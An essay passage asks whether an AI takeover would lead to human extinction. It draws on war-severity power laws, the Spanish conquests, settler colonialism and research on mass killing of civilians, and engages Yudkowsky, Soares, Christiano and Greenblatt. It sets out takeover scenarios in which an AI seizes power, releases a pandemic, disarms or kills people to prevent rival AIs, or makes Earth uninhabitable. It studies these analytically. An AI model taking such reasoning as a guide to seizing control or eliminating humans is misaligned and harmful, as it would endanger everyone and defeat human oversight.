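Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, followed the yearly death tolls of conflicts from 1946 to 2008 and found that big wars mostly start small and escalate. In each further year of fighting, the yearly toll has about a 10% chance of doubling and a 1% chance of growing tenfold or more. Very large civil wars tend to de-escalate, perhaps because a single country runs out of soldiers, but wars between states seemed equally likely to escalate further whatever their size.

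This somewhat supports extending the curve beyond the Second World War, because it suggests that nothing automatically stops a large war from growing. But the study had yearly figures for only 22 wars between states, all much smaller than the Second World War. A war that had drawn in every country could not spread to new ones, and might then behave more like a civil war.

### A different process

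An extended curve is reliable only if the next event comes from the same process as the recorded ones. The wars Clauset studied were fought between human armies, and such wars end when one side surrenders, runs out of money or decides that the war is no longer worth fighting. An AI takeover might involve no battles, and an AI might not stop for any of these reasons, but it might equally have no reason to start killing people.

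As with the extinction rates of other species, the result also depends on which events we count. If we treated AI as a kind of machine and counted deaths from car crashes and factory accidents, which kill a few people at a time, the resulting curve would make even a thousand deaths look remarkable. If we counted wars or epidemics, the curve would be far more alarming. Which list seems right depends on what we already think AI is like.

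*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, an essay by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, suggests choosing by cause. Most catastrophes that killed a large share of humanity were epidemics, famines or wars. Steinhardt argues that a cause with global effects must either start at a global scale, as a change in climate does, or have some way to reach it. Germs can copy themselves and armies can coordinate. AI systems can do both, so he places AI among the possible causes of a global catastrophe. That is a reasonable argument for not treating AI like a car, but it doesn't give a value of α for AI.

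Extending a curve is also a different kind of inference from the a fortiori argument. The power law for wars describes how often wars of each size occur. It doesn't include how large an advantage one side had over the other, so it can't show what happens when that advantage grows.

### From most people to everyone

If AI belongs on the curve for wars, we could read off the chance of an event that kills 8 billion people and call that the chance of extinction. *Can a war cause human extinction* quotes a figure of 3 in 10,000 for any given war, from the political scientist Bear Braumoeller's power law. At the rate of about 52 wars a century in Clauset's data, that comes to roughly 1.6% per century. But these data count only soldiers killed in battle, so for the death toll to reach 8 billion, everyone on Earth would have to join an army and die fighting.

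Vasco Grilo, who wrote that post, got a very different answer by fitting 111 types of curve to past war deaths as a share of world population. *Can a conflict cause human extinction* (Grilo, 2024) describes the resulting chances of extinction as astronomically low and repeats the exercise with data going back to 1400. Stephen Clare, whose own essay had reported Braumoeller's figures, suspected a mistake. In the discussion of *Can a war cause human extinction*, he pointed out that a war across several continents on the scale of the Second World War was impossible before the twentieth century, while about a third of the wars in the older data set began before 1900.

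The economist Robin Hanson shows why it is so hard to settle this kind of dispute with data. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, starts from a power law for war deaths and compares two ways of ending it. One is a hard cutoff, where a disaster strong enough to kill 8 billion people kills everyone. The other is a soft cutoff:

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

Here *T* is the population, *S* is the number of deaths the power law would give if population were unlimited, and *D* is the number who actually die. If *S* and *T* are both 8 billion, *D* is 4 billion and half of humanity survives. Some people live on remote islands, have stores of food or are unusually healthy, so each further step towards zero survivors takes a much stronger disaster. For only 100 people to survive, *S* would have to be about 80 million times the world population.

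Hanson assumes that humanity would need about 100 survivors living close together to recover. With the hard cutoff, he finds that the chance of extinction is about 1 in 1,000 per year. With the soft cutoff, the chance of fewer than 100 survivors is about 1 in 500,000. Both estimates are consistent with every war on record, and they differ by a factor of 500 only because of what Hanson assumes about the last survivors.

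*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* makes this step explicit. It extends a power law to biological attacks that kill more than 5 billion people and estimates the chance that an attack is this deadly at 0.000014. It then assumes that 10% of these attacks would eventually lead to extinction, which gives a 0.0000014 chance that an attack leads to extinction. The 10% is a guess about what happens to the survivors, and more data on smaller attacks would not improve it.

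For AI the guess is even harder. Unlike a war or a disease, an AI could search for the last hundred people on a remote island if it had a reason to, but without one it might leave far more than a hundred alive. How hard it would be to kill everyone depends on practical matters of food, shelter and geography, and needs its own evidence.

Steinhardt's figures suggest that extending the curve to 100% overestimates the rate of extinction, at least for past catastrophes. Since 1500, fast catastrophes that killed at least 1% of humanity have happened about twice a century, and ones that killed at least 10% about once in five centuries. These rates fit a power law with α equal to 1. If it held up to 100%, a catastrophe that killed everyone would happen about once every 5,000 years. Our species has survived for about 300,000 years, long enough to expect about sixty such catastrophes at that rate.

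### The extinction nobody could record

Our survival does not prove that the risk of extinction was low, because observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far, whatever the risk was. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) call this an observation selection effect.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, argues that we underestimate the risk of catastrophe because we can only observe a past that left survivors. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 planets have intelligent life, and that a certain kind of catastrophe strikes half of them and kills everyone in nine cases out of ten. That leaves 500 planets where it never happened and 50 where some people survived it. People studying their own past would find the catastrophe on only about 9% of these 550 planets, though it struck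 50% of the original 1,000. If it had killed everyone every time, nobody would find it in their past, however common it was.

Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that extinction is unlikely. But it isn't evidence that extinction is likely, because we would see the same history if the risk had been zero.

We can avoid part of the problem by looking at other species, whose extinctions we would survive to notice. According to Steinhardt, the fossil record shows about one extinction per species per million years, which is 200 times rarer than once every 5,000 years. This is a much better reason than our own survival to think that the risk from nature is low, but it isn't evidence about the risk from AI, which no species in the fossil record faced.

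Conquered peoples are another such case. When a people died out, its conquerors and neighbours were usually around to record it, so the selection effect hides few of these losses. The survival of so many conquered peoples is therefore fair evidence about what conquerors usually do.

### "Conquest never wiped out humanity"

As the sceptic says, no conquest has ever killed everyone, but none could have. Conquerors were human, so a conquest that wiped out humanity would have had to kill the winners as well. Most conquerors also couldn't reach the rest of the world. As Cirillo and Taleb observe, a war in ancient Italy might affect Gaul but could do nothing to people in Australia. The record therefore contains no occasion when humanity might have died out through conquest, so we can infer almost nothing from it about how such an occasion would end.

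A more careful sceptic would argue that conquerors seldom killed everyone, even among peoples in their power. This argument is better because the conquerors had many chances to do so, and extrapolating a trend doesn't answer it. But it applies to AI only if an AI would have reasons to keep people alive, as Spain's rulers did.

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at zero because it has never happened should therefore raise that estimate in light of the Lucretius problem. But someone who has considered what an AI might want and be able to do, and puts the chance at 1%, has no reason to raise it just because an outcome worse than any on record may be possible.

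## Which differences between AI and past conquerors could turn subjugation into extinction?

Cortés and the officials who came after him had several reasons not to kill everyone in Mexico. They lived off other people's work, they depended on the same air and crops as their subjects, and some of them thought killing Indians was a sin. An AI might have none of these reasons. It might also have a motive for killing everyone that no Spaniard had, because the humans it defeated could build a second AI to challenge it. Any of these four differences might supply the extra premise needed to argue from subjugation to extinction, though some are much stronger than others.

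### A conqueror who doesn't need workers

Cortés rewarded his men with encomiendas, grants of labour and tribute from particular towns. In Peru, the colonial government later made some provinces send a seventh of their adult men each year to work, many of them in the silver mines at Potosí. An encomienda was worthless without people, so the Spaniards lost money when epidemics killed their workers.

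Other colonists had little use for the people they found. An essay on Indigenous Australians at E-IR, an international relations website, distinguishes settler colonies, where the colonists want the land itself, from colonies that preserve a conquered society in order to exploit it. The historian Patrick Wolfe, who developed this contrast, observes in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006) that it affected how Americans defined race. The children of enslaved Black people added to their owners' wealth, and Americans came to count anyone with any African ancestry as Black. Native Americans lived on land that settlers wanted, so officials treated people of mixed descent as less Indian, or as not Indian at all.

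AI could make conquered people's labor worth less than their land. Suppose a family's work brings a conqueror $30 a day, and he could make $10 a day from their land by driving them off it. He will let them stay. If a machine can then do the same work for $2 a day, their work is worth only $2 to him, while their land is still worth $10. The family is now in danger, even though the conqueror is no stronger. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, makes the same point about Native Americans: "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on."

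Dineen's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (Chapters 5 & 6)* (2026) recounts how Yudkowsky and Soares's book compares people with horses, which humans fed and looked after while they were useful. Soares's 2023 essay *But why would the AI kill us?* makes a similar comparison with cows. People keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn the same material into something more useful, and Soares expects the number of cows to fall if lab-grown meat succeeds. An AI might likewise trade with people only until it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

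A standard reply from economists to such fears is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith uses it to argue that people might keep well-paid jobs however good AI becomes. Yudkowsky accepts the principle and works through an example in which Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, yet trade still saves Freedonia one hour of work in 26 and Sylvania five in 50. But the calculation assumes that Sylvania goes on existing. It leaves out the possibility that Freedonia would gain more by seizing Sylvania's land, an option that a superintelligence could consider if it had already beaten humanity.

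A more serious difficulty is that the need for labour often failed to protect the workers. When workers on Hispaniola died, the Spaniards replaced them with people from the Bahamas, and within about thirty years of Columbus's landing the Bahamas were almost empty. On many Caribbean sugar plantations, deaths among enslaved people exceeded births for generations, and the owners bought replacements from Africa. A conqueror who needs labour has a reason to maintain the supply of workers, but that reason protects a particular people only if they are hard to replace.

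Settlers who wanted only land usually didn't kill everyone either. In Australia they drove many survivors onto missions and reserves. Wolfe holds that eliminating a native society can become genocide but is not the same thing, because settlers also eliminated societies by absorbing their members, for example by taking children from their parents.

Australia is a better source for the argument than Mexico because its settlers already had little need for Indigenous workers. AI's lack of need for workers would be a more extreme case of this, whereas an argument from Mexico has to add it as a new premise. But Australia's Indigenous people survived, partly because there was land the settlers didn't want. To argue for extinction, we also need a reason why an AI would leave people nowhere to live.

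### A conqueror who doesn't need air or food

Conquerors have often destroyed food that only their enemies needed. Hunters in North America reduced the bison from tens of millions to about a thousand by the late 1880s, which left the peoples of the Plains dependent on government rations. But the settlers needed grass, water and a bearable climate for their own cattle, which limited the damage they could do without ruining themselves. Machines don't need food, and damp, oxygen-rich air corrodes them, so an AI would have less reason to preserve the conditions that people need to survive.

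*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how people could die without the AI attacking anyone. In its scenario, AI systems in full control build factories and power stations, then use these to build ever more. If nothing motivates the systems to keep humans alive, this industrial growth eventually kills everyone, perhaps by boiling the oceans or using up the living world for energy and materials.

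Boiling the oceans sounds fanciful, but the physics is fairly simple. Almost all the energy that a factory or computer uses ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so our waste heat barely warms the planet as a whole. Suppose that an AI kept doubling this energy use with nuclear fusion, or with solar power beamed down from space, so that the heat came on top of ordinary sunlight. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, which gives a rough formula:

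new temperature = old temperature × (1 + waste heat ÷ absorbed sunlight)^(1/4)

The temperatures are in kelvin, and the Earth's average is now about 288 K, or 15 °C. Nine doublings of energy use would eventually raise it by about 6 °C, and thirteen would raise it to above 80 °C. The formula leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would add to the warming. If energy use doubled every year, thirteen doublings would take thirteen years.

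Soares's essay has two other routes to the same result. One is to burn the living world as fuel. He recalls, without having checked recently, that a square metre of it yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. That is roughly right for land, but the Sun takes less than a thousandth of a second to give off as much energy as all living things contain. An AI with access to most of the Sun's output would therefore gain almost nothing by burning them. The other route is to surround the Sun with energy collectors, which would cause the Earth to freeze.

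Replying to Soares under the essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers climate damage from rapid industrial growth a more important and more plausible danger than the collectors around the Sun. On his view, people would be in danger long before an AI could enclose a star.

Soares argues that even if an AI would do better to build in space, where there is more sunlight and no atmosphere to overheat, an indifferent AI would also use the Earth's resources as long as they yield more energy than it takes to get them. His argument depends heavily on the AI being indifferent, because it might lose very little by holding back enough to spare people. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for an AI not to hold back is a conflict between AI systems. A delay of a few days hardly matters to an AI without competitors, but an AI in a race could lose a large share of everything as a result.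 Soares expects no long struggle of that kind, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead.

Of the four differences, this one comes closest to supporting a conclusion of extinction. It is hard for a war to kill everyone because some people live on remote islands, but an overheated planet would kill them too, without anyone having to look for them. A few people might last longer in sealed shelters, if the AI let them have the energy. But the conquests provide almost no support for this argument, because no conqueror could have made the Earth uninhabitable or lived on it afterwards.

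### A people who could build a second conqueror

Soares also argues that even an AI with no use for the Earth's resources has a reason to make sure nobody builds a second superintelligence. People who have just built one can probably build another, and the second could be a match for the first even though humanity might not be.

Humans defeated by an AI could conceivably build something just as powerful. Past conquerors faced a weaker form of this problem. The Mapuche of southern Chile adopted the Spaniards' horses and kept most of their land out of Spanish hands for more than two centuries. Spanish law barred most natives from carrying swords or riding horses, so the Tlaxcalans' right to bear arms was a privilege. But horses and swords did not make the Mapuche as powerful as Spain, which had a fleet that could cross the Atlantic.

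The Spaniards responded by disarming people, so why would an AI need to go further? It could destroy the few factories that make advanced chips, which are extremely hard to replace. A fishing village without electricity could not build a superintelligence. Soares thinks that killing people would be easier than watching them all, since clever people would keep trying to evade surveillance. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could almost eliminate the threat from humans with a tiny part of its resources. Another commenter suggests that an AI society could easily provide several superintelligent police officers for each human.

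In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe two ways an AI could deal with the threat of rivals built by humans. It could permanently remove humanity's ability to build them, or it could become so strong that no later superintelligence could even slightly inconvenience it. The second may be impossible if some attacks always leave the defender worse off. They also apply the argument to a group of superintelligences that had agreed to divide the world's resources, because its members would not want to share with a newcomer. Neither option requires killing everyone, although that would be one way to achieve the first.

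The motive is also strongest while the AI is still weak. The same page describes preventing rivals as an urgent goal with a deadline the AI doesn't control, which might push a young AI to act too early. A young AI with a narrow lead has the most to fear from a competitor, but it may still depend on people to run its power stations. Once it no longer needs them, it probably has less to fear from competitors. This fits badly with an argument from conquest, which relies on the AI's advantage being enormous.

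The possibility of a rival is new, and it gives an AI an actual reason to attack people. That possibility seems to me a good reason to expect an AI to disarm humanity but a much weaker reason to expect extinction, except during the period when killing people would be easier than controlling them.

### A conqueror with no ties to the conquered

In 1511 the friar Antonio de Montesinos told the Spanish settlers on Hispaniola that they were living in mortal sin, and asked whether the Indians were not men. The next year the Crown issued its first laws to regulate Indian labour. In 1542, after long lobbying by Las Casas and others, it banned the enslavement of Indians and the inheritance of encomiendas.

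These arguments worked, as far as they did, because the Spaniards already believed that human beings had souls and that God would judge murderers. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that people share "an enormous reef of values" which they seldom notice. They expect an AI to lack most of these values. A friar could appeal to a settler's fear of hell, but an AI might have nothing comparable to appeal to.

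The Spanish case also shows that such appeals could achieve little. In Peru the settlers rebelled against the laws of 1542 and killed the viceroy who tried to enforce them, and the Crown dropped its ban on inheriting grants of native labor. The native population kept falling. Religion also motivated conquest as well as restraining it, and Spanish captains read out a demand that native people accept the authority of the Church and the Crown or face war and slavery. An AI without human values would presumably lack religious hatred and the desire for revenge as well as pity.

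AI systems may also share a good deal with us, since they learn from an immense amount of human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this would help much. They think a slight concern for people would become mixed up with the AI's other preferences, just as people who love nature might still remove its parasites. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares points out that humans liked some things about wolves and bred them into dogs. An AI that liked some things about humans might do the same to us.

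This affects what "everyone dies" means. In the discussion under his 2023 essay, Soares says that if an AI replaced people with an improved copy of humanity, he would count that as the AI killing us. Many people would agree. But the supplement also describes an AI that builds people a small world and grants all their wishes, including the spiteful ones, and another that governs them forever by the values of the 2020s. People in those worlds would be alive, so these outcomes are disempowerment, perhaps of a horrible kind, and shouldn't count as evidence for extinction.

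Of the four differences, the absence of moral ties fits most easily into an ordinary a fortiori argument. The Spaniards felt less obligation to Indians than to one another, and an AI might feel even less to humans. If people who shared a human nature and eventually a religion with their subjects could treat them so badly, an AI that shared neither might be at least as ruthless. But this supports only a conclusion about ruthlessness, not extinction, because indifference alone is no motive to exterminate, just as someone with no feelings about ants doesn't go looking for ants to kill.

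### How *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gets from defeat to death

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on more than one of these differences. Put together from the book's supplement, Soares's interview and the reviews, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Current methods of training would give a superintelligence strange goals that nobody chose.
2. It could achieve at least some of those goals a little better with more energy and more computers, so it would keep expanding.
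3. Living, flourishing humans are not the most efficient means to almost any goal, and the AI wouldn't care about them for their own sake.
4. Humanity couldn't stop it.
5. So it would use the Earth in ways that left no room for people, or remove them as a possible source of rivals, and everyone would die.

Yudkowsky and Soares do use a historical comparison for the fourth step, a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*), but it is about who would win. They explain the deaths by the AI's indifference and expansion. Soares told Clearer Thinking that people would die like ants under a skyscraper. In the book's story, as Kraus summarises it, an AI called Sable starts a pandemic on its way to power and later covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels.

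Kraus thinks the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen in the years before anyone builds a superintelligence. Whether a victorious AI would kill everyone is not among them. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* is quite sympathetic to the claim that everyone dies if someone builds a superintelligence with techniques like today's, and objects mainly when the book leaves out the qualification about techniques. Both reviewers disagree with the book mainly about steps that come before the one from AI victory to human extinction.

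*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* describes the last step with an analogy to wolves. Ranchers shoot wolves because wolves threaten their animals, and developers destroy wolves' habitat to build on it. The ranchers correspond to an AI that fears a rival, and the developers to one that wants the land. Wolves have survived both threats in places where few people ranch or build, so the analogy implies human extinction only if an AI would leave no such places for people.

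Asterisk's *More Was Possible* summarizes the reasoning this way: whatever the AI ends up wanting, keeping humans alive won't be the most efficient way to get it. This is plausible, but the conclusion that everyone would die also requires that nothing in the AI's goals, and nobody it had to deal with, would favour keeping people alive. Cities have gardens, for example, because somebody wants them, even though a garden is hardly ever the most efficient use of the land.

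When Christiano complained that the 2023 essay ignored the chance that an AI might care about people slightly, Soares answered that he had only meant to explain why a completely indifferent AI would kill us. He agreed that the case for extinction also needs an argument that AI would be indifferent. *Resources for Chapter 5*, from the book's supplement, accordingly argues both that an AI could nearly always reach its goals more efficiently without people and that it probably wouldn't care about them at all.

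### How much does the conquest still contribute?

Suppose an indifferent AI would go on expanding until the Earth was uninhabitable. Then the example of Cortés arguably supports only the claim that AI could take over, and the new premise alone gets us from takeover to extinction. The example still strengthens the case for extinction, because many people who would grant that an all-powerful, indifferent AI might ruin the planet don't believe that any AI could become so powerful. If the conquests persuade them that a small, isolated force can overcome a much larger one, they should take extinction more seriously too.

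Even this contribution is a little less secure than it looks, because Cortés won with tens of thousands of native allies. An AI that took power as he did would need people throughout the conquest, and could do without them only once it had machines to run its factories and power stations. The Spaniards never stopped relying on their allies. Tlaxcalan warriors fought in their later campaigns too, and Tlaxcala kept its own government under the Crown.

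The other answer gives the conquests more to do. If we compare several of them, the outcome seems to follow what the victor needed.

| What the victor wanted | Example | What happened to most survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and tribute | Mexico and Peru | They stayed and worked under Spanish rule |
| Land | Australia | Settlers pushed them onto land they wanted less |
| Harbours | The Indian Ocean under Afonso | People inland carried on much as before |
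| All the land and none of the labour | No conquest on record | |

Someone who reasons from this table is arguing from the victor's needs as well as its power. The claim is that victors treat people according to the victors' own needs, and that an AI's needs would be those in the last row. We can make this an a fortiori argument too. Australian settlers wanted much of the land and had limited use for the people on it. If an AI wanted more of the land and had less use for the people, we might expect an outcome at least as bad as Australia's. The minimum severity would then rise from subjugation to displacement and mass death.

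The pattern is loose, though. The Spaniards wanted labour from the people of the Bahamas and emptied the islands to get it. The Māori who invaded the Chatham Islands took both the land and the labour of the Moriori. Disease also killed enormous numbers of people the victors would have preferred to keep alive.

It also matters which row we put AI in. If an AI wanted only a few deserts and some metal from the asteroids, the same table would suggest that most people could carry on much as they did in inland India. Yudkowsky and Soares put AI in the last row because they expect its goals to have no natural stopping point. That is a claim about how training shapes AI systems, so we can't test it against past conquests.

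Even so, I think the second answer makes better use of the history. It explains why the conquest of Mexico ended in subjugation, which an argument from power alone doesn't, and it identifies what we need to know about an AI before we predict what it would do if it won. It also counts against relying on the victor's conscience. British officials in London told the governors of Australia to protect Aboriginal people, and settlers took the land anyway. Many of the survivors had somewhere else to go, but an AI that wanted the whole planet would leave humans nowhere to go.

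## Could a greater advantage in power make the outcome milder?

To conclude that an AI takeover would be worse than the conquest of Mexico because AI would be more powerful than Cortés, we have to assume that harm rises with power. There are two good reasons to doubt this. A victor with enormous resources could keep people alive using only a tiny fraction of those resources, and an attacker that nobody can resist doesn't need to massacre anyone to win.

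### What it would cost to keep people alive

A settler in Australia who left a valley to the people living there lost the grazing, which might have been a large part of his income. An AI that left people what they needed would give up a smaller share of its resources as it grew richer, because their needs would stay the same. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so the bodies of 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts.

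| Energy the AI controls | Share needed to run 8 billion human bodies |
|---|---|
| As much as humanity uses now | 4% |
| All the sunlight the Earth absorbs | About 1 part in 150,000 |
| Everything the Sun gives off | About 2 parts in a million billion |

Growing crops and heating homes take far more energy than our bodies use, but a thousand times the last figure is still about 2 parts in a trillion.

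The larger loss to the AI is probably from delay. Rapid industrial growth could make the Earth uninhabitable, so an AI that wanted people to survive would have to slow down or work around them. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's notes on takeover, thinks this would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. The fraction is so small because stars last so long. An AI that started a month late on a project lasting ten billion years would lose about one part in 120 billion of its time.

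An AI could also spare people using fewer resources than it would need to preserve the Earth. It could ruin the planet and keep them alive in shelters, or scan their brains and run them as software, which might take only a trillionth of its resources. Greenblatt counts the scanning as death for anyone who would object to it.

Christiano had guessed at a similar range in his reply to Soares's 2023 essay. He estimated that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's annual income is about $100, and people would happily spend much more than that on preserving nature or on showing respect to gods they don't believe in. He argues that an AI that cared even this little about human survival would let people live. He also accepts that an equally slight preference for their deaths could be enough for it to kill them.

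### Would an AI care even that much?

In a later exchange with Soares, Christiano argued that we shouldn't be surprised if an AI were slightly kind, meaning that it gave weaker existing beings some of what they want. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we know, and he thinks they would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on this kind of kindness. If an AI's preferences are as messy as ours, their many parts give a little kindness more chances to be included. Developers also train AI systems to imitate people, who are often kind, and to treat their users well. None of this guarantees kindness, but Christiano thinks it makes it unreasonable to be nearly certain that an AI will have none.

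Yudkowsky has a well-known reply to the idea that superintelligences would spare us because doing so would take so little of their resources. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with energy collectors would lose that share of the energy by leaving a gap for us. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the businessman Bernard Arnault, with his $170 billion, for $77. Arnault can afford it, but he won't send you the money unless he wants to. Even if he gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money before making three billion gifts, and there are far more possible gifts than that.

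The example is a little awkward for Yudkowsky, because Arnault does give money away. One commenter put his donations at about $100 million, which is more than a million times $77. Another objected that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, which people usually find more reasonable than asking for a present. But the comparison does establish Yudkowsky's narrow point that a wealthy AI could keep us alive with a tiny share of its resources, but its wealth wouldn't make it want to.

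Soares accepts that an AI might have some slight preference that involves people, but he doubts that satisfying it would leave us alive and well. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but if the same $5 could also teach them the meaning of friendship, he would choose that instead. An AI might likewise use a trillionth of its resources on something close to human welfare that it liked better, or grant people's wishes in ways that ruined them. Christiano answers that when normal people try to help a creature and it clearly hates the help, they try something else.

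By the end, Soares said the exchange had made him somewhat more inclined to think an AI might keep people alive but warp them. He was talking about a chance of perhaps one in a thousand or more, so the two still disagreed widely. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky say it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.

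Christiano seems right that one would need a very good theory of how AI systems form preferences to rule out a trillionth part of kindness. But his argument relies on kindness requiring few of an AI's resources, and the same applies to everything else it might do with eight billion people. A tiny preference could lead it to protect them, redesign them or keep them as pets.

### A small share of a very large number

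A trillionth of an AI's resources could still be an enormous amount. Whether the AI would care about the share or the amount depends on how it makes trade-offs. An AI that divides its resources among many interests might use a trillionth of them for almost anything, but one that adds up the value of everything it could get would compare absolute amounts.

A comment on Greenblatt's notes suggests the example of an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. To this AI, killing 8 billion people is as bad as losing 8 million stars. In this example, sparing them would take one part in 100 billion of its resources. If the AI expects to reach 10 billion stars, sparing people means losing a tenth of a star, so it lets them live. If it expects to reach 100 billion billion stars, sparing people means losing a billion stars, so it kills everyone.

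The AI cares about people equally in both cases, and it kills them in the second because it has more to gain. So greater resources make sparing people easier for an AI that measures what it gives up as a share of its resources, but may make it harder for one that counts the stars it gives up. Christiano's argument depends on the AI being the first kind. Humans mostly seem to think that way, but it's hard to say whether an AI would.

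Greenblatt lists other situations in which a slight preference for keeping people alive wouldn't be enough. An AI that cared much more about the near future than the distant one might be unwilling to accept even a month's delay. An AI in a race with other AIs, the danger Christiano stresses, would also lose a lot by delaying. Or an AI might mildly want to keep people alive and never act on it, as companies often neglect cheap things unrelated to their business.

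### Killing out of weakness

In October 1519, on his way to the Aztec capital with a few hundred Spaniards and several thousand native allies, Cortés stopped at Cholula. He claimed to have discovered a planned ambush and ordered an attack on the inhabitants. By his own account, his men killed more than 3,000 people in two hours. The following May, he left about a hundred men in the capital under Pedro de Alvarado. Alvarado had them slaughter unarmed Aztec nobles at a religious festival, apparently because he feared an uprising, and the massacre provoked the Aztecs to revolt.

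Historians still disagree about whether there was an ambush at Cholula, and the Tlaxcalans had their own quarrel with the city. But on both occasions a small, vulnerable force killed people it claimed to fear. A conqueror whom nobody could hurt would have had much less reason to strike first or to terrify the survivors into obedience.

Greenblatt thinks the same could be true of AI. A weaker AI might have to kill a large part of the population, perhaps with a pandemic, to be confident of winning. It might keep killing if the survivors could still threaten it. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. A stronger AI could take control with fewer deaths, possibly almost none, and might find it useful to keep some human allies for a while. Christiano adds that a weak AI might make threats to get people to back down, and then carry them out.

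### When do states kill civilians?

Political scientists have studied why governments deliberately kill large numbers of civilians in some wars and not in others. We can use their research to check whether such killing is associated with the attacker's strength, the threat it faces or its goals.

Threat clearly affects how likely mass killing is. Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay (2004) compared 147 wars from 1945 to 2000 and found that mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in others. Among guerrilla wars, it was much more likely if the rebels had strong local support or posed a major military threat. The paper's title, *Draining the Sea*, alludes to Mao Zedong's comparison of guerrillas to fish that swim among the people. An army that can't catch the guerrillas may try to kill or remove the people they live among. Valentino's book on mass killing, which Kalyvas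 (2016) quotes, describes it as a strategy that leaders use to achieve their main ideological goals and to "counter what they see as their most dangerous threats".

Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, studied wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found two main causes of attacks on civilians. One is a government's desperation to win and to save its own soldiers in a long war of attrition, which led Britain to try to starve Germany by blockade in the First World War. The other is the wish to annex land whose inhabitants the attacker may see as an immediate danger and as future rebels. Greater power should make desperation less common, but an attacker can want land however strong it is.

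The best evidence for a milder outcome comes from the 1991 and 2003 wars in Iraq. Downes argues in *Targeting Civilians in War* that the United States and its allies could avoid deliberately targeting civilians in these wars because they quickly defeated much weaker opponents. But these were democracies with norms against killing civilians, and an AI might lack such norms. The quick victory in 2003 also led to years of fighting in which a great many Iraqi civilians died.

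Formal promises of restraint don't seem to protect civilians much. In *Covenants Without the Sword*, Valentino, Huth and Croco looked at all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that governments that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer civilians. Civilians fared worse in long wars, in wars of attrition or counterinsurgency, and when a state had expansive aims.

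Colonial wars are a harder test for the idea that strength makes an attacker milder, because the colonial power usually had better weapons and far greater resources than the people it fought. MacDonald (2023), in *Civilized Barbarism*, collected 193 cases of a state fighting a colonial war between 1816 and 2003. The state targeted civilians in 76% of them, compared with 31% in wars between states. Mass killing, which he defines as intentionally killing at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years, was also more common, at 12% against 6%. Downes had found that colonial powers targeted civilians in only 29% of 84 cases. MacDonald suspects that the difference comes from his more complete list and from recent historical work that uncovered more abuses.

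MacDonald also estimated how much the risk to civilians depended on the kind of colonial war, allowing for the colonial power's overall military capabilities and other factors.

| Feature of the colonial war | Increase in the estimated chance that the state targeted civilians |
|---|---|
| The opponents relied mainly on guerrilla tactics | 18 percentage points |
| The opponents were of a different perceived race | 46 percentage points |
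| The colony had a substantial settler population | 61 percentage points |
| The colonial power ruled through local intermediaries | 34 percentage points |

The figure for race is the least reliable, because it changes depending on which other factors the calculation includes. The large figure for settlers fits Downes's point about land, since settlers often used wars to seize land. When a government ruled through intermediaries, it was usually because it was too weak to police the territory itself. It relied on local forces and let them do as they liked.

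A stronger enemy sometimes got better treatment than a weaker one. In 1845 and 1846 the East India Company fought the Sikhs, who had a large modern army, and did not systematically burn their villages or crops. In 1855 it faced the Santals, a tribe in Bengal who raided villages, indigo factories and railway works. The Company had a far greater advantage over the Santals, but it systematically destroyed their villages, partly because of how the Santals fought.

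The German campaign against the Herero, in what is now Namibia, is an even clearer counterexample. German troops defeated the Herero in August 1904 and drove them into the desert. That October, when the Herero were no longer a serious military threat, General Lothar von Trotha ordered his men to shoot any who remained in the colony. More than half of the Herero died, and by some estimates as many as 80%. Fear can't explain most of this killing, and Germany's overwhelming advantage didn't prevent it.

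Wood (2014), in *Opportunities to kill or incentives for restraint?*, argues that stronger rebel groups in civil wars have more opportunity to kill civilians but less incentive to, and that the balance depends on where they get their support. Rebels who rely on local villages for food have a reason to protect the villagers that rebels with foreign money lack. An AI that had its own robots and power stations would be more like the rebels with foreign money. Lacina, in *Explaining the Severity of Civil Wars*, studies battle deaths rather than killings of civilians, and finds that lower death tolls are more strongly associated with democracy than with the state's military strength.

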